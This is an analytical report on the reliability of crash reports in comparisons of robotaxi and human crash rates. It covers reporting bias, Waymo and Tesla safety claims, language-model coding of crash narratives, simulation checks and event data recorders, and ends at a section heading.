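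It also does not support a claim that a driving system would have avoided a particular crash. Suppose a company reconstructs the left-turn collision from the police report, using the true distance of 60 meters, and its system completes the turn in 3.0 seconds. The system gets across safely if the oncoming car is traveling at the reported 40 mph, but is hit if the car is traveling at its true speed of 50 mph.

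## How do reporting errors distort comparisons with human drivers?

Comparing crash counts avoids having to invent the speeds and distances that a simulated test needs. But the comparison is fair only if both counts include the same kinds of crash, and robotaxi operators have had to report many minor crashes that human drivers would never report to the police. An analyst who overcorrects for this difference can make robotaxis look safer than they are.

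### How unequal reporting changes the ratio

Most studies compare crashes per mile:

rate ratio = (ADS crashes / ADS miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

A ratio of 1 means that the ADS crashes as often as human drivers do, and 0.40 means that it crashes 60% less often. If some crashes never reach the data, the analyst sees a different number:

observed ratio = true ratio × (share of ADS crashes counted / share of human crashes counted)

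Unreported crashes don't distort the ratio of robotaxi to human crash rates if both groups report the same share of their crashes. Suppose instead that human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles and report half of them, while a robotaxi fleet has 3 and its operator reports them all. The true ratio is 3/8, or about 0.38, but the ratio in the data is 3/4, or 0.75, so the fleet's advantage looks much smaller than it is.

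Reporting half is realistic. NHTSA's latest estimate, which Waymo quotes on its Safety Impact page, is that the police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. (Elsewhere the same page gives 69.7% for property damage, perhaps a misprint for 59.7%.)

Nobody knows precisely what share of human drivers' crashes goes unreported. A telephone survey sponsored by NHTSA in 1981 put it at 47%, and another, completed in 2010, put it at about 30%. To correct for unreported crashes, an analyst should multiply the police count by 1.4 if 30% are missing and by 2.5 if 60% are. According to the National Academies, the reporting rate is lowest for crashes that injure motorcyclists and cyclists, so one national correction won't suit every type of crash.

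The opposite error arises when analysts discard minor robotaxi crashes so that the rest resemble the ones people report. Suppose that human drivers have 4 police-reported crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 2 that are equally serious, for a true ratio of 0.50. If the narratives for 18% of those robotaxi crashes omit the detail that shows the crash was serious, such as an air bag deployment, the analyst counts only 1.64 crashes per million miles and gets a ratio of 0.41. There's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

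A simpler mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a robotaxi operator counts only its own car. In national figures for 2022 cited by Waymo, police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The rate of crashed vehicles is the right one to compare with a robotaxi fleet's. Using 1.9 instead inflates the ratio of the robotaxi rate to the human rate by almost 80%.

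### Comparing the mix of crashes

Jang (November 2026) avoided the need for mileage data by examining which type of crash is likely once a crash has happened. The study could therefore include every operator that files under the SGO, but it can't show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers.

Jang began with 3,773 SGO reports and removed older versions, duplicates, parking lot crashes and reports that failed other tests. This left 2,450 distinct crashes from 2021 to 2026. Jang could compare only 828 of them with crashes by human drivers, because the human data came from CRSS and ended in 2024.

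CRSS contains only crashes that reached the police, so Jang needed a way to pick out the robotaxi crashes that were serious enough to match. The study used two definitions of reportability and claimed a difference only if it appeared under both:

- **A severity threshold:** someone had at least a suspected minor injury, a vehicle needed towing, or an air bag deployed.
- **A reasonable-person test:** the language model's "yes", "maybe" or "no" from the narrative, as described earlier.

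The threshold uses structured fields, so slanted wording can't affect it, but it treats every tow as a sign of a serious crash. The reasonable-person test can take the circumstances of a tow into account, but it depends on what the operator chose to write. Of the 828 crashes, the threshold kept 243 and the test kept 295, counting the "maybes".

Two differences held up for driverless vehicles. The share of their crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human crashes. If these made up 10% of human crashes, for example, they would make up 2.3% to 4.6% of driverless ones. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

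The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. The language model that coded the crash types put too many crashes in this category, so correcting its errors makes the driverless share even smaller. Underreporting probably also makes the difference look smaller than it is, because a person who hits a pole with nobody around can drive home without reporting it, while a robotaxi operator has to report it.

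The result for turns depends more on the model, because no structured field identifies these crashes. The model would have to have missed more than half of them to explain the gap, which seems like a lot. As a check, Jang assigned to this type every collision with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The driverless share was still only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. But when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated vehicles operate, the ratio rose to 1.24, so the check no longer ruled out an extraction error.

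A crash type can make up a smaller share of crashes simply because other types increased. For Waymo, at least, mileage data suggest a real drop. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers over 56.7 million miles. As Jang notes, the biggest reduction was in intersection crashes between vehicles, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries fell significantly too.

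Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) seem to disagree. They found that automated vehicles were nearly twice as likely as human-driven ones to be in a crash while turning. But they combined ADS with driver assistance and didn't separate turns across traffic from other turns. Jang considers the two results not directly comparable and doesn't try to reconcile them.

Jang also compared how often vehicles strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. Among human drivers, the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1, because an ordinary two-car rear-end crash has one of each. For driverless vehicles it was 0.12, meaning that other vehicles hit them about eight times for every time they hit another vehicle. Because there were few crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.23.

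Abrupt braking could lower the ratio by causing robotaxis to get hit more often, without making them any safer. Jang's data can't settle whether this happens, but crash rates per mile offer some evidence that Waymo's cars don't get hit unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended driverless Waymo cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though that figure rests on 13 crashes and its margin of error just includes no difference.

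### Three traps in the federal files

Jang documented three features of the SGO files that can produce false differences even if every company fills in its form honestly.

When a car has no driver on board, Waymo enters "None" in the field for the type of driver or operator, whereas Cruise used a code for a remote operator. A search for "None" finds 456 of the 828 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including the remote code raises the total to 576 and lowers Waymo's share to 79%, but may also add crashes in which a person was steering remotely. Jang therefore reports the main results both ways.

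A study of "driverless cars" that includes only crashes marked "None" in effect covers Waymo and leaves out Cruise, whose crashes were different. Teoh and colleagues judged 37% of the crashes with the remote code to be possibly reportable to the police, compared with 17% of those marked "None".

Tows are also a misleading measure of crash severity. When a human driver's car is towed, the damage is probably serious, but a robotaxi may need a tow because a light bump knocked a sensor out of alignment or because company policy forbids it to continue. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed towing and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Damage alone can't explain this difference, since the automated vehicle is usually standing still when someone hits it.

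If an analyst counts every tow as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes appear to make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way 2.2 times as large a share. When Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle, the ratio for sideswipes fell to 0.34 and no backing crashes remained, so the apparent problem with backing came entirely from how fleets recover their cars.

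Empty vehicles distort injury comparisons. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but about half of the driverless vehicles that crashed had nobody on board. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. When the driverless vehicle had passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, which narrows the gap to about 22 points. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the original gap.

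That adjustment is rough, because only 80 of the crashes involved an occupied vehicle, and a trip with a passenger may follow busier roads than a trip to the next pickup. Putting fewer people at risk of injury is a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it, but it isn't evidence that the software drives more gently.

### When the narrative is silent

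The extraction tests showed that operators often leave out the facts that make a crash reportable. In Jang's data, such omissions removed from the reportable group:

- 7.5% of the crashes with an injury;
- 17.9% of the crashes with a deployed air bag;
- 46.3% of the crashes for which the company had named a police agency.

An analyst can easily close the first two gaps by reading the boxes for injuries and air bags instead of relying on the text. The air bag figure is almost the same as the 18% in the worked example above, so someone who used only the narratives could easily make an error of that size.

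The police figure is harder to interpret because an officer may stop when a robotaxi is blocking a lane and leave without writing a report. Some of those crashes may therefore have been as minor as they sounded. If the model did miss 46.3% of the qualifying crashes, a true ratio of 0.50 would appear as 0.27.

Damage may be the biggest gap. The SGO form has no codes for how badly a vehicle was damaged, so Jang could not check the narratives' descriptions of damage against anything. If an operator describes a crushed door as "damage to both vehicles", an analyst will probably treat the crash as a scrape, and no other field will show the mistake.

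### How the Waymo studies adjust for reporting

In a Waymo study, Kusano and colleagues mostly adjusted the human crash data. They concentrated on outcomes that appear in both kinds of report, such as injuries and air bag deployments. They increased the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. They did not adjust the air bag rate, because nobody has estimated how many air bag crashes go unreported.

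This approach makes little use of the narratives, relying on them to decide whether a crash counts as an injury crash only if the company entered the severity as "Unknown". The drawback is that the results depend heavily on the correction being right. The approach also assumes, as Teoh and colleagues note, that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor crashes that operators do report.

Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without the 32% correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo would have to have missed more than 500 injury crashes, on top of the roughly 180 it reported, for its rate to match that uncorrected human rate.

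Reporting errors are even less likely to explain the air bag result. Waymo's rate was 0.29 per million miles, compared with 1.61 for human drivers. Counting any human air bag crashes missing from the police data would make Waymo's advantage larger, and a deployed air bag is hard to overlook. Waymo uses its own video to find air bags that deployed in a third vehicle, and this is the only part outsiders can't fully check.

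The choice of human baseline can affect the comparison more than underreporting does. The table compares the human injury-crash rates in Teoh and colleagues' study with Waymo's benchmarks, with and without the 32% correction. All rates are per million miles and exclude freeways.

| City | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
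| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

The correction explains almost the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but only a small part of it in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area there, including Oakland, while Waymo used county data and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. California's police records also often lack coordinates, so Teoh and colleagues had to match many crashes by place name and may have missed some.

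Waymo's weighting seems reasonable, since a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in the suburbs. However, its San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below Waymo's own benchmark but only about 47% below the benchmark from Teoh and colleagues. The periods and definitions differ, so this comparison is rough, but a reader who sees only the 90% figure can't tell how much of the gap depends on the choice of area.

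### What it would take to overturn the 68% figure

Teoh and colleagues instead left the human police data as they were and filtered the robotaxi crashes with their own reasonable-person test. Two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and all three discussed it if they didn't. They counted every crash in which the data showed that an air bag had deployed, without relying on the text.

Their filter reduced 372 driverless Waymo crashes to 64. Without it, Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate instead of 68% lower. The result therefore depends on whether three people were right to exclude the other 308 crashes, most of them minor, based on accounts that Waymo wrote.

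At the human rate of 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars would have had about 203. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if 139 of the 308 discarded crashes, or 45%, were ones that people would normally report.

The police fields offer a way to test this. Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the ones they thought reportable. They took this as a sign that their estimate was conservative, since the police had not been involved in many of the crashes they counted. But they discarded so many more crashes than they kept that, across all operators, their percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted as possibly reportable. Their estimate may therefore be slightly too low.

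At the same percentages, about 83 of Waymo's driverless crashes would have had police involvement. The table shows how the result would change under this assumption and under a much harsher one.

| Assumption | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Teoh and colleagues' judgments | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Count crashes with police involvement instead | about 83 | 1.66 | 59% lower |
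| The coders missed 46.3% of reportable crashes | about 119 | 2.39 | 41% lower |
| Break-even | about 203 | 4.06 | Same |

Vague or slanted narratives could thus reduce the 68% figure to around 50%, but it's hard to see how they could reverse the result. A plausible error in mileage couldn't reverse it either. Waymo supplied the mileage itself, but to erase the difference, it would have to have driven only about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported.

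Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports or SGO narratives. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo took part in that study too. Liability claims also mostly leave out crashes in which someone else was at fault.

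The more detailed results are much easier to overturn:

- **San Francisco:** Waymo's rate was 35% lower, based on 25 crashes. Another 14 would have erased the difference.
- **Austin:** Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but it had only two crashes there.
- **Cyclists:** Waymo's rate was 19% higher, based on three crashes. The true rate could be anything from about 60% lower to nearly four times as high.
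- **Deaths:** Waymo had none, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so this shows very little.

A single misread narrative can noticeably change a result based on two or three crashes. The human rate is also an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, so even an accurate 68% would not show that Waymo's cars drive as well as a sober person who is paying attention.

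### Tesla's robotaxis and the "four times worse" claim

In February 2026, several months before Tesla released its narratives, the Fortune article *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) made a much less careful comparison. It divided an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin by 14 reported crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla, an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis about four times worse. Using a figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, which Gioino attributes to NHTSA, the article found them eight times worse.

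The figure of one crash per 500,000 miles appears to be based on crashes rather than crashed vehicles, because it equals 2 per million miles, close to the 1.9 crashes per million miles in the national data. At the correct rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, human drivers would have had 2.6 crashes over the same distance instead of 1.6, and "eight times" would become about five.

The bigger problem is that the 14 crashes include events that human drivers rarely report. In two, the Tesla backed into something at 1 or 2 mph, and in another, it was stopped when it and a bus collided. Because the narratives were redacted, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could follow Teoh and colleagues in picking out the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

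If the share were the same 22% that Teoh and colleagues found across all operators, about three of the 14 would count, or 3.8 per million miles, close to the 3.5 for human drivers in Austin. If all 14 counted, the rate would be 17.5, five times the human rate. The true rate is probably in between, since Tesla's reports began after NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some of the most trivial crashes. But that range is far too wide to support any headline.

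The narratives that Tesla later released suggest that its software was not to blame for most of its crashes. That doesn't refute the claim either, because the human baseline also includes crashes that weren't the driver's fault. Excluding those crashes from Tesla's count alone would bias the comparison in its favor. The fair way to narrow the comparison is to apply the same severity threshold to both sides.

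Other unknowns could make the software look worse or better than it is. The mileage estimate builds on Tesla's figure for paid miles, so if the estimate omits driving between rides, the true crash rate is lower. But a safety monitor was on board in these crashes, and monitors may have prevented others, so the software could be worse than its record.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe this as a general problem with AI systems, in which people rank performance using data that a regulator collected to spot failures. They argue that anyone making such a comparison should first state what the events are meant to measure, how much opportunity they had to occur, where the system operated, and who decided what to record. The Tesla calculation has problems on all four points. NHTSA's own staff are more cautious. Espeland (2026), in *Crash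 Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, presents statistics from the SGO files with the warning that "no safety claims are being made".

Better reporting would remove some of this guesswork. In an April 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked the agency to require every company to report monthly mileage by location, forbid companies from redacting whole narratives, and add codes for types of damage, such as a scratched bumper or a dented panel. With mileage data and damage codes, a researcher could have checked the Tesla claim quickly.

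## How can unreliable reports be detected?

An analyst who has only a crash report can look for gaps and contradictions in it. Checking whether the report is true requires outside evidence, which is harder to get and often unavailable. The table lists the main checks, starting with those that need the least evidence.

| Check | Evidence needed | A defect it catches | A defect it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
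| Completeness | The report | No location | A wrong location |
| Narrative against structured fields | The report | The narrative mentions texting, but the distraction box says "no" | The driver hid the phone, so neither mentions it |
| Public records | Maps, weather records | A crash placed in the middle of a lake | A parked van that blocked a driver's view |
| Physical possibility | Speeds and distances, or a simulation | A car that couldn't have arrived in time | A false speed that still allows a collision |
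| Other accounts | An earlier version, or another party's report | A detail that the company added later | An omission that both accounts share |
| Recordings | Recorder data, sensor logs or video | A driver who understated their speed | Why the driver pressed the pedal |

### Blanks and contradictions

Empty narratives are the easiest defect to find. Rafe and Das report that 8.24% of Texas crash records had an empty narrative in 2017 and none did in 2025. An analyst who counted mentions of phones over those years without checking for empty narratives could find an increase even if drivers' phone use hadn't changed.

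A completeness check does not detect incorrect entries. For example, it would have accepted "level" when officers in the Indiana study entered it for a crash on a slope.

The next step is to compare the narrative with the report's coded fields. Bharati and colleagues cite early work by Wu and Heydecker, who used software to find contradictions between plain-English crash descriptions and coded records. The National Academies' *Strategies to Improve Reporting of Impaired and Distracted Driving* (2026) describes a recent attempt in Wisconsin. Researchers trained a program on crashes from 2019 to 2021 to identify words, such as "texting" and "coffee cup", that were common when officers had marked a crash as distracted driving. They then ran it on crashes from 2022 that officers had not marked as distracted driving.

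The program picked out 1,096 crashes. The researchers read the narratives for 329 of them and agreed with the program about 310. They estimated that officers had failed to mark about 1,033 distraction crashes, equal to 6.8% of the number officers did mark.

The program did worse with alcohol, where the readers confirmed only 68% of the sample. Without their check, the researchers would have overestimated the number of unmarked alcohol crashes by almost half. For drugs, the readers confirmed 28 of 56. Some of the program's strongest clues were apparently people's names, which had appeared by chance in a few of the marked crashes.

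The program examined only unmarked crashes, so it couldn't find any that officers had marked by mistake, as Kentucky officers did with most of their "secondary" crashes. A routine check in New Zealand looks for that kind of error. According to *Report of Crash Data Quality January 2026* (2026), only 60% of drivers police had coded as over the alcohol limit or refusing a blood test had a matching result or refusal on record. Police may still have coded some of the other 40% correctly, since a test result can arrive late or go missing.

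Outsiders can compare the narrative in a robotaxi report with its checkboxes only if the operator makes the narrative public. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) supports keeping the reporting order but objects that companies can redact "potentially critical incident details". Published narratives also tend to omit facts rather than contradict them. If an operator ticks the air bag box but doesn't mention the air bag in the narrative, a program that looks only for contradictions will miss the omission.

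When a report's narrative and coded data conflict, someone still has to work out which is right. For a study of 1,493 ADS crashes, NHTSA (2026) had a team of analysts review the narratives and coded data together before assigning a crash type. Texas officers write about 557,000 narratives a year, so the state would need a way to choose which ones people read.

### Which narratives should a person read?

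Rafe and Das tested one way to choose, using Jev, a model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev takes a narrative and a list of questions, such as whether a driver was using a phone, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The researchers asked 27 questions about each of 195,857 narratives, which cost about $30. At that price, processing all 5 million Texas narratives from 2017 to 2025 would cost $774.

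The probabilities are useful for this only if they are calibrated, meaning they match how often the correct answer is "yes". Suppose Jev gives a probability of 0.9 for phone use to each of 200 narratives. If it is calibrated, about 180 of them will mention a driver using a phone. If only 120 do, a safety office that accepted all 200 would add 80 false cases to its count.

To measure Jev's calibration, three people with graduate training in transportation safety labeled a sample of 400 narratives, which gave 2,416 usable judgments. Jev's average probability was 4.8%, but the factors were present in 2.7% of cases, after weighting the sample to represent Texas. Adding up the raw probabilities would therefore overcount the factors by about 80%.

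Rafe and Das corrected this by fitting a curve that converts Jev's probabilities into the rates the human readers found. They fitted it on half the narratives and tested it on the other half. The average gap between the probability and the true rate fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.7. Each reader needed only three or four hours to produce the labels.

Very rare facts caused a different problem, because Jev never gave a probability below 1% in 2.4 million answers. It flagged 0.12% of narratives as mentioning a pregnancy, but the average probability it gave was 1.18%, about ten times as high. Most of that average came from narratives to which Jev had given the 1% minimum.

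Jev flags narratives to which it assigns a probability above 0.5. An office can use human labels to set thresholds so that at least 90% of the flags it accepts without review are right. It then accepts the most confident flags and has a person read the rest. Across all questions combined, people would need to read only 0.8% of the flags, or 6.9% if Jev was wrong in every case that the human readers found unclear or disagreed about.

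The share of flags that people would have to read varies widely by question. It is almost zero for drug use and hydroplaning, 14% for medical emergencies and 72% for driving the wrong way. Jev flags about 8,000 wrong-way crashes a year in Texas, so someone would have to read roughly 5,700 narratives for that question alone.

This method also leaves the unflagged narratives unread. Jev was right about 96% of the vehicle defects it flagged, so by this measure nobody needs to review those flags. But it found only 54% of the defects that the narratives mentioned. An office that wanted every report of failed brakes would miss nearly half of them, with no review backlog to indicate a problem.

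The human labels also show how often a mismatch between the narrative and the coded boxes reflects a missing code. When Jev flagged a factor that the officer hadn't coded, the readers found it in the narrative 59% of the time. The figure was 90% for phone use, so those mismatches are usually gaps in the coded record. It was 15% for unworn seat belts, where a mismatch is usually an error by Jev. Officers code phone use in about 730 injury and fatal crashes a year, and Rafe and Das estimate that the narratives would add another 1,330.

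A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give better probabilities. Rafe and Das measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases found. Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher F1 than Jev (0.967 against 0.908), but its probabilities were slightly further off. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest F1 of the three, at 0.885, and by far the best calibration. Anyone who wants to use such a model on robotaxi reports would have to repeat the tests with operators' narratives, because company lawyers write differently from Texas police officers.

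Rafe and Das told their annotators to label what the narrative stated, not what had probably happened. So even a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.99 for "brake failure" means only that the officer almost certainly wrote that the brakes failed.

### Maps and physics

Salsabil and Elbaum check reports against outside evidence in TRACE, their program for turning fatal crashes into simulations. The reports come from FARS, so state employees have already checked them for accuracy and consistency. Each contains between 1,000 and 1,500 fields. TRACE works as follows:

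1. It discards any report that lacks map coordinates, a road layout or the vehicles' general movements. For this benchmark, it also discards crashes that didn't involve exactly two vehicles.
2. It downloads the road network around the crash from OpenStreetMap and converts it for the CARLA simulator. It discards the report if the coordinates aren't on a road.
3. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, estimates where each vehicle started by working backward from the reported speeds, angles and sequence of events.
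4. The program checks that both starting positions are on the road and that the vehicles face the reported way. If not, it sends the error back to the model and asks for another estimate, up to a fixed number of tries.
5. It runs the simulation and compares the result with the report.

The map check in the second step can catch a mistyped coordinate that places a crash in a field, but not one that places it on the next street over. TRACE also picks five points on each converted map and compares the distances between them with those on the original. This tests the conversion, so a failure would not be evidence of an error in the officer's report.

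The feedback in the fourth step makes the model's guess about the car's starting position fit the road and the report, but it can't show that the car started there.

In the last step, a simulation passes if it meets three conditions:

- The vehicles collide within 5 meters of the reported location.
- Each vehicle's point of contact is within two clock positions of the reported one, where 12 is the front of the vehicle and 6 is the rear.
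- Each vehicle turns left, turns right or goes straight, as reported.

Salsabil and Elbaum allowed some error because drivers may swerve at the last second without anyone recording it. But the tests are easier to pass than they appear. TRACE sends both vehicles toward the reported crash location, so any collision will probably happen near it. The clock test accepts 5 of the 12 positions, so if an officer recorded a hit squarely on a car's front, a simulated hit near either front corner would also pass, even though the other car would have to come from a rather different angle.

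Salsabil and Elbaum began with 100 randomly chosen reports and ended with 52 simulations:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Excluded: bridge, tunnel or other feature that needs a road at more than one level | 17 |
| Excluded: incomplete information | 10 |
| Excluded: inconsistent crash location | 8 |
| Excluded: no collision in the simulation | 13 |
| Kept | 52 |

Only 18 of the 48 exclusions were clearly due to the report, which gave incomplete information or an inconsistent location. Another 17 crashes, on bridges and similar structures, were excluded because CARLA's conversion tool flattens every road, and the reports on them may have been very good.

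The 13 simulations without a collision are harder to interpret. An officer may have recorded a false speed, or the language model may have put a car in the wrong place. To tell which, a researcher could rerun each crash from many starting positions. If the vehicles didn't collide from any reasonable position, the report would be the most likely source of the error.

A physics check can detect a false statement only if the report gives enough of the other numbers. If a police report of the left-turn crash described earlier left out the distance between the vehicles, TRACE's language model could compensate for a false speed by starting the oncoming car a little closer, and the false speed would pass every test.

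The 52 remaining reports are therefore consistent enough to simulate, which is a much weaker standard than accuracy. The figure of 18 out of 100 is also not an error rate for police reports, because it leaves out every mistake that looks plausible and comes from fatal crashes, which get far more attention than nonfatal ones.

### Comparing two accounts of the same crash

The SGO files contain multiple versions of many reports, but analysts usually keep only the latest. Jang removed 437 filings this way, and NHTSA also uses the latest version for its charts. This is sensible for counting crashes, but changes between versions can help identify unreliable reports. An analyst could compare the versions before discarding any, and look closely at reports in which the company later added an injury or changed its description of what its vehicle was doing.

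Two companies sometimes report the same crash. Jang found that NHTSA's incident identifier linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and General Motors and 139 from Waymo and Transdev, a transport contractor. Another five pairs of reports had no shared identifier, but their narratives cited each other's report numbers.

Paired reports of the same crash from General Motors and Cruise are useful for removing duplicates but are a weak check on accuracy. General Motors owned Cruise, so its report could easily repeat Cruise's account. The SGO files contain no police reports or statements from other drivers, which would be much better evidence because police and other drivers have no reason to protect the operator.

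The way analysts find duplicate reports can also hide disagreements between them. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injury prediction, compared possible duplicates on the time of the crash, the other party, both vehicles' movements and the severity of injuries. After this and other cleaning, 1,477 crashes remained. If two companies reported the same crash, but one wrote that the robotaxi was stopped and the other that it was turning, a strict match on movements would treat their reports as two separate crashes. The analyst would then count the crash twice and miss the contradiction.

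### Why Cruise's report would have passed

No check could have detected Cruise's omission of the dragging without a recording. The omission left no blank on the form because there was no box for whether the car moved again after it first stopped. The account was consistent with the map and physically possible, since a car can hit a pedestrian on a city street and stay where it is. The ten-day report repeated the same narrative, so comparing the two versions would have made the account look more trustworthy.

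Checking a report for internal contradictions catches carelessness better than dishonesty, because a false account can be consistent. A check will flag a report in which an officer typed the wrong state, but it probably won't flag a company's report if lawyers have reviewed every sentence. If an analyst ranked reports by the number of checks they passed, the most carefully edited ones could rank highest, whether or not they were true.

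### What event data recorders capture

A recorder can expose a consistent falsehood because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. In the left-turn example, the oncoming car's recorder would show that the driver was going 50 mph.

Recorders cover very little time, though. The federal standard in force since 2012 requires two readings per second for the five seconds before the crash. A car at 50 mph travels about 37 feet between readings, so the recorder could miss a brief tap on the brake. NHTSA research found that five seconds was often too short to capture the important maneuvers in crashes at intersections or when a car leaves the road.

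NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore lengthened the recording period to 20 seconds, with ten readings per second, for cars built from September 2027. Carmakers objected that they would have to redesign parts. A recorder holds the latest readings in temporary memory and must save them even if the crash cuts off the car's power, so more data may require a larger backup power supply. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gave carmakers more time. A quarter of each large manufacturer's cars must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Millions of cars with the old recorders will still be on the road long after that.

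Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that opposed the delay, noted that more than 99% of new vehicles already have a recorder. But the standard applies only to vehicles that have one and doesn't require manufacturers to install one. The carmakers' trade association warned that the original deadline might have led some companies to disable their recorders.

A recorder also doesn't have to save anything unless the car is jolted hard enough or an air bag deploys. A car that hits a pedestrian may barely slow down, and a robotaxi that scrapes a pole at 2 mph won't come close to the threshold. So recorders are least useful for the minor crashes that make up most of the robotaxi files, and for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, where the police are most likely to hear only one side.

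Vehicles sometimes store several records, and it isn't always obvious which one belongs to the first impact. This was true in 39 of the 277 rear-end crashes that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied in *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis*, using NHTSA's in-depth investigations. Analysts without training in crash reconstruction got 36 of those 39 cases right (92.3%).

A system of language models matched the researchers' answers in every trial, but it first used the narrative and the diagram to work out what had happened. If an officer confused the two vehicles, the system might choose the wrong record, and the recorder data would seem to confirm the officer's mistake. Anyone who uses recorder data to check a narrative should try to match the record to the crash using physical evidence, such as which end of the car was damaged.

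Even the right record shows only what the car did. It can show the accelerator's position, as in the Katy crash, but not the reason for it. It doesn't show the color of the traffic light or whether a van blocked the driver's view. A severe crash can also destroy the data, as the fire in the Spring crash nearly did.

### Robotaxi logs and video

A robotaxi's cameras and other sensors can fill many of these gaps. They record other road users as well as the car itself, don't need a hard impact to start recording, and can keep recording after the crash. In the Cruise case, a recorder that saved only the seconds before impact would have missed the dragging.

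Raw recordings can reveal errors that the software's interpretation of them would repeat. An ADS tracks the objects it detects around it, and a log of those objects will contain the same mistakes the system made on the road. Cruise's car failed to detect the woman underneath it, so a list of detected objects was unlikely to show her, but the video showed what had happened to her.

Video is also incomplete. A camera on the robotaxi can't show what the other driver saw, and it is hard to estimate an approaching car's speed from the picture alone. Someone also chooses where the clip starts and ends. If an operator's clip begins one second before a van hits the robotaxi from behind, viewers can't tell whether the robotaxi had braked for a plastic bag three seconds earlier.

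Who controls the recorded data depends on the type of vehicle. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, recorder data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and anyone else generally needs consent, a court order or another legal exception to access it. A driver who owns an ordinary car therefore has some control over evidence that may contradict their account. A robotaxi's operator typically controls the recorder, the sensor logs and the video.

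People other than the owner might also interfere with the data. In its comments on the 2026 rule, a group from the engineering association IEEE warned that someone could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and delete the data. It asked NHTSA to adopt a standard that would lock the data with digital keys and record whether a person or the automation was driving. Recording who was driving would help with Tesla's teleoperator crashes, in which the company's entries left it unclear who was in control. The group also wanted NHTSA to keep the 2027 deadline, but the agency delayed it.

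Regulators can obtain much more information than they routinely collect. NHTSA can demand records when it investigates, and in the Cruise case, an email was enough to get the full video. The public cannot do this, so researchers who work from the SGO files must either trust the operator's narrative or leave it out.

NHTSA could use a small random audit to estimate how often narratives contain serious errors. Each year it could pick 100 reports at random, request the unedited recording from 30 seconds before each crash until the vehicle finally came to rest, and compare it with the narrative. If none of the 100 had a serious error, NHTSA could be fairly confident that the rate across all reports was below about 3%. Companies would also write every narrative knowing that someone might check it against the video.

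## What does it cost to exclude unreliable reports, and what are the alternatives?

Deleting incomplete and contradictory reports leaves cleaner data, but it introduces selection bias if the deleted crashes differ from those that remain, as they often do. A few facts are enough to describe a car hitting a stopped robotaxi from behind. A report of an intersection collision has to cover two paths, the order in which the vehicles arrived, and perhaps a traffic signal, so its author has more to leave out. If an ADS also performs worse at intersections, deleting incomplete reports disproportionately removes the kind of crash it handles worst.

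### An example with 100 crashes

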